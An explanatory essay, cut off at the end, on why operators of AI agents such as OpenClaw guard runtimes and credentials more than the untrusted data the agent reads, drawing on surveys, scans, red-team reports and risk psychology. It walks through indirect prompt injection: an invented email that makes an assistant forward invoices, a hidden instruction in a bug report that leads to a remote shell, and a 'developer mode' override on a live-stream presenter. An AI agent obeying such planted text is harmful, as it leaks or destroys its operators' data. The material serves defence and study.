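# Why people who run AI agents secure the runtime and the credentials but neglect the data the agent reads

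## How an AI agent can be attacked through its runtime, its credentials and its data

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files and messages, run commands and act on accounts on someone's behalf. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into the model, a memory, a set of tools and the environment that the tools reach. Retrieval tools bring in information, for example by searching the web or reading a file, and execution tools change something outside the agent, for example by sending an email or running a command. The agent's operator is the person or small team that sets it up and runs it, whether or not they wrote any of its code.

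OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent of this kind, built as a personal assistant. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025 under another name. The operator installs it on a laptop or a rented server and talks to it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. A central program, the gateway, connects those apps to the language model and the tools. According to OpenClaw's security guide, the assistant can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use network services and, if the operator connects WhatsApp, message anyone. Version 2.0 came out at the end of August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists its changes, including some to installation, memory, plugins and security.

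An attacker can target an AI agent through its runtime, its credentials, or the data it reads.

### The three layers

The runtime is the machine on which the agent's software executes, with its files, processes and network ports. In an ordinary OpenClaw installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine. OpenClaw's *Security* notes that the ready-made container images also accept connections from other machines by default, and the developers tell operators to pair this setting with authentication. Runtime isolation means running the agent in a container, virtual machine or sandbox that limits which files, processes and networks it can reach. In OpenClaw this is optional, and without it the tools run directly on the host machine. Turning on the sandbox moves the tools into an isolated environment but leaves the gateway outside. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* calls the result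 "not a perfect security boundary". *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a flaw, since patched, in a component used by many containers that could let a crafted container reach the host's files.

Credentials are the keys and tokens an agent uses to prove to other services that it may act. OpenClaw keeps some of them in a folder in the operator's home directory and others in its configuration, so anyone who can read those files can use the accounts. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, describes a researcher who did so through control interfaces that operators had left open to the internet. One usual remedy is a scoped credential, which permits only the few actions a task needs, so a thief gains little by stealing it. The other is to keep the key away from the agent. Docker (2026) describes a sandbox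 whose network proxy adds the keys to outgoing requests, so the agent has no keys to leak.

The data layer consists of everything the agent reads that someone else wrote. A data channel is any route by which this content reaches the agent: email, web pages, documents, issue trackers, tool results, and the agent's own memory of earlier reading. An attacker can use these channels without an open port or a stolen key, by putting text where the agent will probably read it. Kim and colleagues class this person as an external adversary, who has the least access of any attacker they consider but is still "highly realistic". OpenClaw's guide acknowledges that restricting who may talk to the agent does not prevent such attacks, because an agent that takes orders only from its owner will still read web pages and attachments written by strangers. Memory makes the exposure last longer. MITRE found that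 OpenClaw stored web text, user commands and the output of third-party add-ons in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each and no expiry date.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Most software keeps commands and content apart. A language model does not, and the reason lies in how an agent produces an action:

1. The program around the model assembles a single text. It contains the operator's standing instructions, the current request, descriptions of the available tools and whatever the tools have returned so far, such as the body of an email.
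2. That text becomes one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.
3. The model computes a likely next token from everything before it, adds that token to the sequence, and repeats. Some of the resulting text is a request to use a tool.
4. The surrounding program carries out the request.

A model follows the operator's words over an email's, if it does so at all, only because of a tendency it acquired in training. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that inside the model there is neither data nor instruction, "only ever 'next token'". He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command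 and the user's text to the database separately so that it cannot execute the text, but nobody has found an equivalent for language models.

Partial substitutes exist. OpenClaw wraps outside content in markers that name its source, and strips out special symbols that an attacker could use to fake a change of speaker. Model developers train their systems to rank the operator's instructions above anything in a document. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the content they mark, and training makes a model likely to follow the ranking without guaranteeing that it will.

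OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* reports a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks on agents, in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user, so the figures leave out harm done openly. Even the lower rate is worrying when attackers can keep trying for free. If attempts were independent, which they are not quite, an attacker who sent 200 emails with a 0.5% success rate would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

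Training the model to ignore every instruction in the content it reads would not work either, because operators often want it to follow some of them. Someone who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the steps on the program's web page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several American universities, treats this as a separate problem from telling instructions and data apart, because even with perfect labels an agent would still need a reliable rule for when a newly found instruction is safe to follow.

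### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which the agent follows text from a data channel as if its operator had written it. In the direct form, the attacker types to the model. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that many developers now confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking (talking a model out of its own rules) and so dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model's vendor. The operator bears the loss from an injection.

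An attacker can use an agent's permissions by writing text that the agent will read. A stranger who cannot open the operator's mailbox can send an email that causes the agent to open it. The stranger never obtains a password, and every service involved receives a valid request from an authorised client. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with privileges uses them on behalf of someone who has none. A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it acts. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it has no dependable way to make that check, and that designers should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

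Rashidi separates the question of whether an attacker can mislead the model from the question of what happens next. An injection gains the attacker nothing if the surrounding system refuses the resulting action. This is the basis of the case for containment, which means limiting what a misled agent can do. The weakness of containment is that the system must recognise the action as one to refuse.

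Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for when an injection can lead to data theft. The agent must have access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and some way to send information out. An attacker can then have the agent fetch the data and send it to them. Operators tend to provide the third condition without noticing, because an agent can send data out in many ways. A tool that can request a web address can include data in the address, and so can an image that loads automatically or a link that the user clicks. Willison writes that vendors whose products researchers had attacked this way usually responded by blocking the way data got out. When an operator combines tools from several makers, no vendor is in a position to do that.

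The rule covers only data theft. An agent hijacked by prompt injection can delete files even if it has no way to send data out, and MITRE lists data destruction among the possible results of attacks on OpenClaw.

### An invented example: the invoices

In an invented example, a two-person firm runs an assistant that reads incoming mail, files invoices and answers routine enquiries. The assistant runs in a container with no open ports and no access to the laptop's other files. Its token only allows it to read and send mail from one mailbox. The partners have also set up egress control, which limits the outside addresses the agent can send data to, so it can reach only the mail provider and the model provider.

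An email arrives from an unknown address. It looks like a supplier's enquiry, but its text contains a hostile instruction. The assistant fetches the email in its hourly check, and the message enters the model's context alongside the partners' standing request to handle their email. The model then searches the mailbox for invoices and forwards them to an outside address. The mail provider checks the assistant's token and allows this because the token permits sending. The partners' usual morning summary lists the message as a supplier's enquiry.

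The firm has lost a year of invoices, with its clients' names, prices and bank details. Yet no process left the container, and no file outside it changed. The token never leaked, and the assistant used it as the partners had allowed. All the traffic went to an approved address, because outgoing mail is supposed to go to the mail provider.

The precautions kept the same email from reaching the partners' tax records or installing a program on the laptop. With a broader token, the loss might have included every account the partners own. But the precautions could not distinguish a wanted forward from an unwanted one. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a sandbox controls whether an agent has access to information, and some other mechanism has to control where the information goes afterwards.

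A mailbox supplies the whole trifecta by itself, because its contents are private, anyone can write to it, and it can send messages. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, works through a very similar attack and gives three ways to block it. The operator can let the agent process mail only from trusted senders, narrow the part of the inbox it sees, or allow it to write only to approved recipients. Each would probably have protected all or most of the invoices, but each would also stop the agent from doing some of what the firm wanted, such as answering new customers. OpenClaw's developers suggest having a separate agent with restricted tools read untrusted mail. They also warn that although the software already gives each incoming Gmail message its own conversation, this doesn't change the agent's permissions.

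| Layer and typical control | What it stops | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime: container, virtual machine or sandbox | Access to other files and programs on the host | Misuse of accounts the agent may legitimately reach |
| Credentials: scoped tokens, keys kept out of the agent's reach | Use of other accounts; theft of the key itself | Harmful use of an action the token permits |
| Data: filtering or marking content, restricting actions after the agent has read it | Some hostile text; with restrictions, the forwarding itself | Attacks that a filter misses; entry through an open port or a stolen key |

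### What an operator can see

The layers also differ in how easily an operator can inspect them. Before any attack, an operator can check whether a port is open, whether a key is in a readable file, and whether a configured sandbox is switched on. A visible layer is one whose state the operator can check directly in this way.

OpenClaw has a security audit command, and its *Security audit checks*, as of December 2026, lists about 120 checks. One raises a critical alert if every user of the machine can read the configuration file, and another warns if the gateway password is shorter than 24 characters. The command can fix some of the problems it finds, mostly loose file permissions. None of the checks examines incoming emails or web pages. A few relate to prompt injection, but they cover only the settings around it, such as whether strangers can message an agent that runs commands or whether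 a small, easily misled model has powerful tools.

It is hard to see how one could give the same kind of answer about the data an agent reads. A request to forward last month's invoices may be worded the same way whether it is a routine one from the firm's accountant or an attack by a stranger. David C warns against filters that search for known bad phrases, since an attacker can always find another phrasing. Often the operator can't see the instruction at all. *WP Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, by the security company Imperva, reports tests of several routes into OpenClaw, and the victim could not see the injected instruction in any of them. OpenClaw's developers fixed those flaws in version 2026.4.23. The traces an attack leaves also look like the agent's normal work. In the invented firm, the only sign is a forwarded message in the assistant's sent folder,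 and sending messages is part of the assistant's job.

Logs can help a little. David C recommends recording tool use and investigating failed calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right. The trifecta, unlike the hostile text, is a property of the set-up, so the two partners could have identified it on the first day even if they couldn't recognise a malicious email. They could have written down that their assistant reads strangers' mail, sees every invoice and can write to anyone.

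## What operators protect, and how good the evidence is

An operator can check a port in a minute but has no way to check an email that has not arrived yet, so one would expect most of the effort to go into ports, keys and containers. This is hard to confirm because nobody seems to have recorded how much time or money the operators of AI agents spend on each layer. Researchers have instead collected what operators write to one another and tell interviewers, while security companies have scanned and attacked the agents themselves. Operators who give advice talk mainly about the runtime and the credentials, yet outsiders keep finding unsecured runtimes and credentials.

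### What OpenClaw users report and recommend

The most detailed record is *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026), a study from York University in Canada. It draws on more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums about OpenClaw and related tools, all from January to July 2026, and 358 issues with a security label from OpenClaw's GitHub repository, where its developers track faults. Two language models first filtered the posts, under a prompt that favoured keeping doubtful cases. Human annotators then read the 1,218 posts that both models had kept, and retained 162. A similar check reduced the GitHub issues to 180. The researchers treat their totals as a lower bound because the models may have discarded relevant posts, although spot checks found none.

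To compare posts with bug tickets, the researchers matched each report to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's standard catalogue of software faults. A report could match several entries. One post described an open gateway, a disabled sandbox, plaintext credentials and missing logs, and each counted separately. This produced 521 coded weaknesses in eight categories. The researchers also found practical advice in 315 of the 1,787 comments under the 162 posts, and divided it into 543 suggestions in seven groups.

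Matched by name, the two lists compare as follows:

| Category of weakness | Share of 521 weaknesses | Group of suggestions with a similar name | Share of 543 suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 35.3% | Access control and least privilege | 27% |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 18.4% | None | – |
| Injection | 16.7% | None | – |
| Execution (unsafe plugins and dependencies) | 11.7% | Trust in plugins and their supply chain | 12% |
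| Secrets | 6.7% | Credential management | 10% |
| Network | 4.2% | Network security | 10% |
| Resources (runaway use of tokens or computing) | 3.5% | None | – |
| Monitoring | 3.5% | Monitoring, auditing and runtime defence | 14% |
| None | – | Isolation and containment | 17% |
| None | – | Human approval | 10% |

Access control, isolation, credentials and network limits together account for 64% of the suggestions. One commenter recommended giving the agent a GitHub token "that only allows it to create pull requests". Another wrote that nobody should run OpenClaw "on bare metal". The seven categories add up to 100%, which leaves no separate category for handling untrusted content. Yet these users have heard of the threat, since the paper takes its title from a post warning that a malicious email, web page or document could make the agent leak data or run commands.

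The blank beside injection is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. Data exposure, a larger category, also has a blank, because the researchers sorted weaknesses by what goes wrong and suggestions by what the operator should do. That blank doesn't mean OpenClaw users ignore leaks, since scoped tokens, sandboxes and closed ports all help against them.

Access, secrets and network faults make up 46% of the weaknesses, while 64% of the advice goes to the matching layers. But many of the exposure reports concern readable keys and configuration files. If these faults also count as runtime and credential problems, the 46% rises to 65%, about the same as the share of advice. The surplus advice is then on monitoring and human approval, which take up 24% of the suggestions, while monitoring and resource faults make up only 7% of the weaknesses.

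Some of that surplus probably reflects forum users' attempts to deal with prompt injection. An operator who approves every outgoing message can stop an injected one, and "runtime defence" could well include checks on incoming text. In one GitHub issue, a user complained that thin logging made prompt injection hard to detect, and the fix was better logs. Akhond and colleagues also connect runtime inspection and approval with prompt injection. So advice on prompt injection exists, but most of it seems to apply after the hostile text has reached the model.

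The comparison is uncertain for other reasons too. The injection category combines prompt injection with improper input validation, an old kind of bug in which a program accepts data it should have rejected. Improper input validation is the category's most frequent entry, and the GitHub issues are mostly about it, whereas the Reddit posts lean towards prompt injection. The 16.7% also pools the two sites, while all 543 suggestions come from Reddit. Comments also respond to the post above them, so a thread about an exposed gateway will fill up with advice about gateways.

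Most importantly, the study is poor evidence of which protections OpenClaw users have put in place, because someone can recommend a container without using one, or build an email filter and never post about it. The study is still good evidence that permissions and isolation come to mind first when users discuss safety.

### Twenty-eight independent developers

Interviewers can learn what people think of before anyone suggests an answer. For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 Chinese developers who build agents alone or in small groups and release them directly to users. Most had answered notices on the social networks Rednote and WeChat, and only one had a background in security or privacy. The interviews averaged about 40 minutes and dealt with agents the developers had built.

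One developer raised prompt injection unasked, comparing it to attacks on databases. Eight recognised that somebody could use crafted prompts against their agents, for example to steal the instructions they had written. One of the eight ran a digital presenter for live video, and a viewer posted a comment that invoked "developer mode", told the presenter it was now a cat, and made it meow 100 times. Nothing was lost, but viewers' comments are data the presenter reads, as emails are for other agents. Eleven of the 28 interviewees did not know of threats such as model evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input so that a model misjudges it, even when the interviewer named them.

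One in 28 participants mentioned prompt injection first, though knowledge of it was somewhat wider. Another participant had learned to counter it in training at a company. Still, it was clearly not one of these developers' main concerns. They worried about hallucinations, harmful answers to children, copyright, and leaks of users' identities. The researchers argue that the developers thought as users would, and so mistook the ordinary failings of language models for security risks.

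Their reasons for doing little were mostly practical. Nine put off security and privacy work until the product had grown or someone had threatened it, and nine cited a lack of time, money or computing power. Ten passed part of the responsibility to others, usually the platforms. One said that if something happened on a provider's servers, "that's their problems and responsibilities". Six explicitly left out controls on their own servers because they assumed that a reputable service was already secure.

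The operators were also not well placed to learn otherwise. They picked up what they knew from social media, news, friends, AI chatbots, their users' complaints and their own experience, and five drew on earlier corporate jobs. Before connecting an outside service, 21 of the 28 rarely looked at its formal documents, such as the privacy policy. One explained that they would need the service whatever the document contained.

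This evidence supports the claim that small developers neglect prompt injection, but it undermines the claim that they secure everything else. These developers had not put their effort into securing the runtime instead. At the design stage, 21 of them took precautions, typically by collecting less personal data or choosing a well-known provider. Yet 13 admitted that they sent users' data to outside services or stored it without encryption. They seem to have neglected security in general, not just prompt injection.

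Zhang and colleagues warn that their counts are not statistics and that their volunteers may be more engaged than other developers, in which case awareness elsewhere would be even lower. The sample also includes several developers who made companions, tutors or presenters for the public, and a hostile message can do less harm through a chatbot that cannot open anybody's mailbox than through an OpenClaw assistant.

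### Larger teams and the makers of agents

Bigger teams seem to contain their agents on purpose. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. Reliability was the main difficulty, ahead of security. The teams handled security by restricting their agents. Six gave the agent read-only access, and three ran it in a sandbox. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Many respondents were recruited through events and courses at Berkeley, and the work finished in November 2025, before the rush to OpenClaw. It therefore describes an earlier and more professional group than the hobbyists on Reddit.

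Surveys that ask only about security may miss some protection against hostile data, because developers may have added it to make their agents reliable. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they accepted less capable agents in exchange for more control, to make them reliable. Ten of the Chinese developers had tied their agents to fixed workflows because they feared hallucinations. Such restrictions also limit what an injected instruction can achieve.

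Operators depend on whatever protection the makers supply, and it is often unclear what that is. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information on 30 prominent agents. They found sandboxing documented for nine, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. The other agents may still have sandboxes, but a customer has no way of knowing. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares four agents whose code is public and concludes that each has only some of the available protections. As a first step, it suggests that a developer could improve any of the four by adopting protections the other three already have.

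### Exposed installations

OpenClaw became popular at the end of January 2026, and several security companies promptly searched the internet for copies that strangers could reach. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 such copies on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. Other counts range from under a thousand to half a million.

The counts differ mostly because the number of installations was rising daily and the companies were counting different things. Censys searched, at a single point in time, for web pages carrying the title of OpenClaw's control panel. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported more than 30,000 instances for the security company Bitsight, counted over nearly two weeks. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* describes a search for installations that announced themselves through a network discovery protocol. In February the security vendor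 SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances on 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, so a count of addresses would have been almost 30% lower.

CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, puts SecurityScorecard's later February peak at 135,000 instances and compares it with 63,070 live instances in Censys data for 31 March. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, cite public reports of about 500,000 instances in late March, far more than either figure, but did not do a scan themselves. Dates cannot explain the eightfold gap between the 500,000 and the Censys count, because both are from the same few days. The Censys count is the better figure because it comes with a published query that others can run again.

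Strangers cannot always use an installation that they can reach. Censys noted that most of the instances it saw still asked for a token. The University of Hong Kong's alert *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* counted just over 900 gateways with no authentication. Other installations have a password but also a known flaw, and Li and colleagues cite more than 15,000 that an attacker could take over through published vulnerabilities. Estimates of the vulnerable share differ even for one company's scans. Infosecurity Magazine gives 63%, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* flags 35.4% of deployments. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that only a minority ran the latest release, although patches existed for several serious flaws.

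SiliconANGLE blames OpenClaw's defaults, reporting that it accepted connections from every network unless the operator restricted it. Censys reports that by default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Both may be partly right, since OpenClaw's container images behave differently from its ordinary installation. If so, some operators exposed their gateway when they followed the forums' advice to run the agent in a container.

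Nobody knows how many people run OpenClaw, so none of these counts gives the share of operators who left their systems exposed. But the counts show that thousands of people failed to secure the layer that is easiest to inspect. Many seem to have fixed the problem since. CyberDesserts attributes the drop from 135,000 to 63,070 to patches, firewalls and safer settings after the publicity. That is plausible, but the two numbers come from different companies, and some people may have lost interest and switched OpenClaw off.

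The same article warns against treating a smaller count as better security. When an operator closes OpenClaw's port, the agent disappears from the scans but keeps reading the same mail with the same permissions. SecurityScorecard concluded that the immediate danger was access and exposed infrastructure rather than the agents' autonomy. It may be right, but it scans for open ports, which doesn't show what emails an agent reads.

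### What attackers hired by the owners found

Scanners look at agents from outside. Companies also ask specialists to break in. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* sums up six months of attacks by the chipmaker's own red team, a group that tests systems by attacking them. When the team managed to exploit an agent, it usually found the same faults:

- People could use the agent without specific permission. Several agents held individual users' credentials and answered anyone on the internal network.
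- The agent's tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited its outgoing connections.
- It could read secrets in plaintext.

An operator could have discovered each of these weaknesses before any attack. The weaknesses also made one another worse. An agent that can run commands can print the keys stored in its environment, and the testers collected tokens from files, command histories and code repositories. Where egress control blocked a direct connection, the testers persuaded the agent to reveal secrets in the chat.

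The protections on these agents fit poorly with the usual account, in which operators secure the runtime and the credentials but neglect the data the agent reads. The precaution the testers found most often was a system prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model to judge the first. The owners had tried to stop the model from being misled, using a method the testers routinely defeated, and had left the network and the secrets open. OpenClaw's users recommend nearly the opposite to each other.

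NVIDIA does not say how many agents it tested or what share had each fault, and its list covers only the agents it could exploit. Most of these were chat-connected agents inside companies, and the testers could often talk to them directly, which a stranger sending an email cannot do. NVIDIA also includes its own sandbox among the remedies it recommends. But its red team had ample opportunity to find well-sealed runtimes, and open ones were common enough that it built its advice around them.

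Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, give a closer view of two commercial products that their team at IBM Research attacked in 2025. One was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes repairs. Its developers had put real work into its command line. They permitted only listed commands, screened those for dangerous options, and blocked the symbols that redirect output. The attack went as follows:

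1. An outsider files a bug report and hides instructions inside a link that has no visible text. A person reading the page sees blank space, but the model receives the raw text.
2. The repository's owner, who suspects nothing, adds the tag that sets the assistant to work.
3. The assistant follows the hidden instructions and calls `sed` or `find`. Both are on the permitted list, and both have little-known features that can start other programs.
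4. The testers now have a remote shell in the assistant's container. From there they can reach storage that holds copies of other repositories.

When the testers asked afterwards what had been protecting the system, the developers replied that users who tag an issue are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". They had also relied on the company's cloud, which had hosted ordinary applications safely. The cloud's monitoring raised no alarm because the malicious activity came from a trusted internal service.

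The other product let customers build chatbots with tools, including a Python interpreter. Its makers had imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before going live. The testers found a container with unrestricted outgoing connections, leftover certificates and details of internal services. Files also remained after the session that created them ended, so one customer might have read another's.

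Two products are too few to show how common any of this is. The GitHub assistant is the clearest example of lopsided effort within a single system. Its developers inspected the commands in detail but gave little thought to the bug reports that would produce them. However, they had not sealed the container either, so they neglected more than the data.

Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026, and offer one reason why operators get visible settings wrong. OpenClaw has permission lists for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with complicated rules about which overrides which. An operator can read every setting and still misjudge what they allow in combination. The reviewers sort OpenClaw's defences into permission lists, runtime isolation and security analysis, but the markers that OpenClaw puts around outside content fit none of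 these categories. A few data-channel defences may likewise be hidden within the York researchers' seven groups.

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports on the AI Risk Quadrant, in which independent researchers scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents in the second quarter of 2026. They found Willison's lethal trifecta in 98% of them. That figure measures what the agents can do, not whether an attack on them would succeed. An operator who wants to avoid the combination will rarely find an agent without it, and so will usually have to remove one of the three conditions themselves.

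Containment was also patchy. As a class, agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard scored zero for checking their output and for blocking the routes by which data can escape. The researchers could not independently verify 83% of the defences vendors claimed, and isolation was among the hardest to verify. Someone who self-hosts OpenClaw can inspect its sandbox, but the customer of a cloud service has to rely on the vendor's claims. Vendors score higher if they publish evidence, so a low score may partly reflect secrecy.

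### Discussed more than secured

These findings show too many exposed gateways, keys and containers in 2026 to conclude that operators in general secure the runtime and neglect only the data. Some do, probably including the professional teams that limit their agents to reading.

OpenClaw's users discuss prompt injection as a danger, but most of their advice concerns permissions, isolation, keys and networks, and very little concerns the content the agent reads. The evidence for this imbalance in attention and advice is moderately good in this community and thinner elsewhere. Whether operators also put less work into protecting content is unknown. Finding out would require recording how a sample of operators spend their time and then inspecting their installations.

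An imbalance does not prove that operators are making a mistake. If most real attacks came through open ports and stolen keys, they would be right to talk mostly about those. There are four possible explanations for the imbalance. Operators may focus on exposed ports and stolen keys because these are easy to notice, both in the news and on their own screens, while a poisoned document looks like any other document. They may let scanners, audit commands and checklists define the job, and stop when they finish the list. Defending against hostile content may not be worthwhile for a small operator if the cost is certain, the benefit is doubtful and somebody else bears part of the loss. Or operators may have judged correctly that nobody can reliably stop hostile text from misleading a model, and that it is sensible to limit what a misled agent can do.

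## The view that conspicuous threats draw the effort

Operators deciding what to protect have almost no figures on which attacks are likely, so they have to guess. The first explanation is that they go by whatever comes to mind, and so overrate the risk from exposed gateways and leaked keys. This is right only if people judge risks by how conspicuous they are, and if the resulting misjudgement changes how they divide their effort. Psychologists and economists have tested both ideas in the laboratory, though not on people who run AI agents.

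### Judging a risk by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, described a shortcut they called the availability heuristic, in which people estimate how common or likely something is from how easily they can think of examples. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

One study asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. The median estimate for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third. It is easier to search memory for words that begin with K than for words with K as the third letter. In another version of the study, paying people for accurate answers made no difference.

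Ease of imagining has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked other groups how many different committees of a given size ten people could form. Ten people can form as many committees of eight as of two, because each choice of two members leaves out the other eight. But the estimates generally fell as the committees grew, probably because small committees are easier to picture.

Most people can picture a thief using a stolen password, but they need to know something about how a language model reads text to picture a supplier's email making an assistant forward a year of invoices. An operator could therefore underrate the risk from the email even if the news covered both attacks equally.

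The news probably covers exposed gateways more than poisoned emails, because security companies could give journalists counts of the gateways, but nobody could scan the internet for the emails. *Availability*, an online essay from Read the Sequences, recounts a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and three others in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, perhaps because people talk more about murders, although suicide was twice as common.

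Economists have a more exact account of how a conspicuous outcome can distort a choice. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, consider a person choosing between two options whose results depend on what happens. An event is salient if the two options would then leave the person with very different payoffs. If the payoffs are x and y, one formula for salience is

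|x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ)

where θ is a positive constant. The person ranks the possible events by salience and multiplies the probability of the event in place k by δ^k, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. If δ is 1, the person uses the true probabilities. The smaller it is, the more the salient events dominate.

Suppose the two partners with the invoice assistant have one free afternoon, enough time either to secure their gateway or to restrict what the assistant does with mail. Each measure completely prevents one attack. The gateway attack has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $10,000. The mail attack has a 3% chance and would cost $5,000. Securing the gateway leaves an expected loss of $150 from mail, and restricting mail leaves $100 from the gateway, so they should restrict mail. But the gateway attack is more salient because it would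 cost more. With δ at 0.5, the mail attack loses half its weight relative to the gateway attack. The partners in effect compare $75 from mail with $100 from the gateway, so they secure the gateway.

In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's older account of risky choice, people generally give unlikely outcomes too much weight, so on that theory alone operators should overreact to prompt injection as well. Bordalo and colleagues argue instead that people overweight an unlikely outcome only if it is salient and otherwise underweight it, which fits the supposed neglect of hostile data better. However, salience in their theory depends on payoffs, not publicity, so an injection that caused as large a loss as a break-in would be just as salient. Their theory therefore explains the neglect only if operators imagine a smaller loss from injection or do not think of the attack at all, and availability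 would have to account for that.

Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and security writer, has long distinguished between feeling secure and being secure, since a person can be one without the other. An operator who worries about break-ins will feel safer after closing a port. The more the operator worried, the greater the relief, but the worry may have little to do with the size of the danger.

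### How misjudged odds misdirect a budget

Even someone who has thought of every attack may misjudge the odds. In many experiments people have treated small probabilities as larger than they are, and large ones as smaller. In 1998 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a formula for this:

w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^α]

Here p is the true probability and w(p) is the probability as the person perceives it. The number α lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the person sees probabilities correctly, and lower values mean more distortion. With α at 0.5, the formula gives:

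| True probability | 1% | 10% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived probability | 12% | 22% | 37% | 72% | 90% |

The right-hand end of the table matters most for security, because it shows why first precautions seem more valuable than they are. If an attack is certain to succeed and a small precaution lowers its chance of success to 99%, this person feels as if the chance had dropped to 90%.

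In *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020) worked out how this affects a security budget. An attack graph is a map of a system in which each point is something an attacker might control and each arrow is a step from one point to the next. Each step has a probability of success, and if the defender spends x on a step, that probability is multiplied by e^−x. The attacker has to succeed at every step of a route, so the probability of completing it is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The attacker takes the route with the highest probability, and the defender tries to make that probability as low as possible.

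Along a single route, only the total spending matters, because e^−x times e^−y is e^−(x+y). A unit spent on a step that every route shares protects all the routes, rather than just the one protected by spending on a side branch. Abdallah and colleagues prove that, with one target and equal starting odds, it is optimal for a defender to spend everything on the smallest set of steps that blocks every route. They also prove that a defender with α below 1 will reject this plan whenever a larger, separate set of steps would also block every route.

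A small invented example has two routes that share their last step. The defender has 3 units to spend, and any undefended step is certain to succeed. The best plan puts all 3 on the shared step, which leaves the attacker a chance of e^−3, or 5.0%. Now suppose the defender has an α of 0.5 and considers moving 0.2 units away from the shared step, so that each branch gets 0.1:

1. On each branch, the attacker's true chance falls from 100% to 90%. To the defender it seems to fall to 73%.
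2. On the shared step, the true chance rises from 5.0% to 6.1%. To the defender it seems to rise only from 17.7% to 18.8%.
3. Over a whole route, the true chance has risen from 5.0% to 5.5%. The defender thinks it has fallen from 17.7% to 13.7%.

So the defender makes the move, and continues until each branch has a quarter as much as the shared step.

| Plan | Shared step | Each branch | True chance of a successful attack | Chance as this defender perceives it |
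|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 3 | 0 | 5.0% | 17.7% |
| Plan this defender prefers | 2 | 0.5 | 8.2% | 12.0% |

The defender has made a successful attack about 65% more likely while believing that they have cut the risk by a third.

The damage depends heavily on α. At 0.8 the defender moves less than a fifth of a unit, and the attacker's true chance is 5.4%, hardly worse than under the best plan. The damage also depends on the system. In *MORSHED*, Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues (2020) simulated attacks on six networks, including a power grid, an online shop and an internet telephone service. With α at 0.4, the defender lost between 2.4 and 18.7 times as much as one who saw the odds correctly.

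### What students did with 24 units of defence

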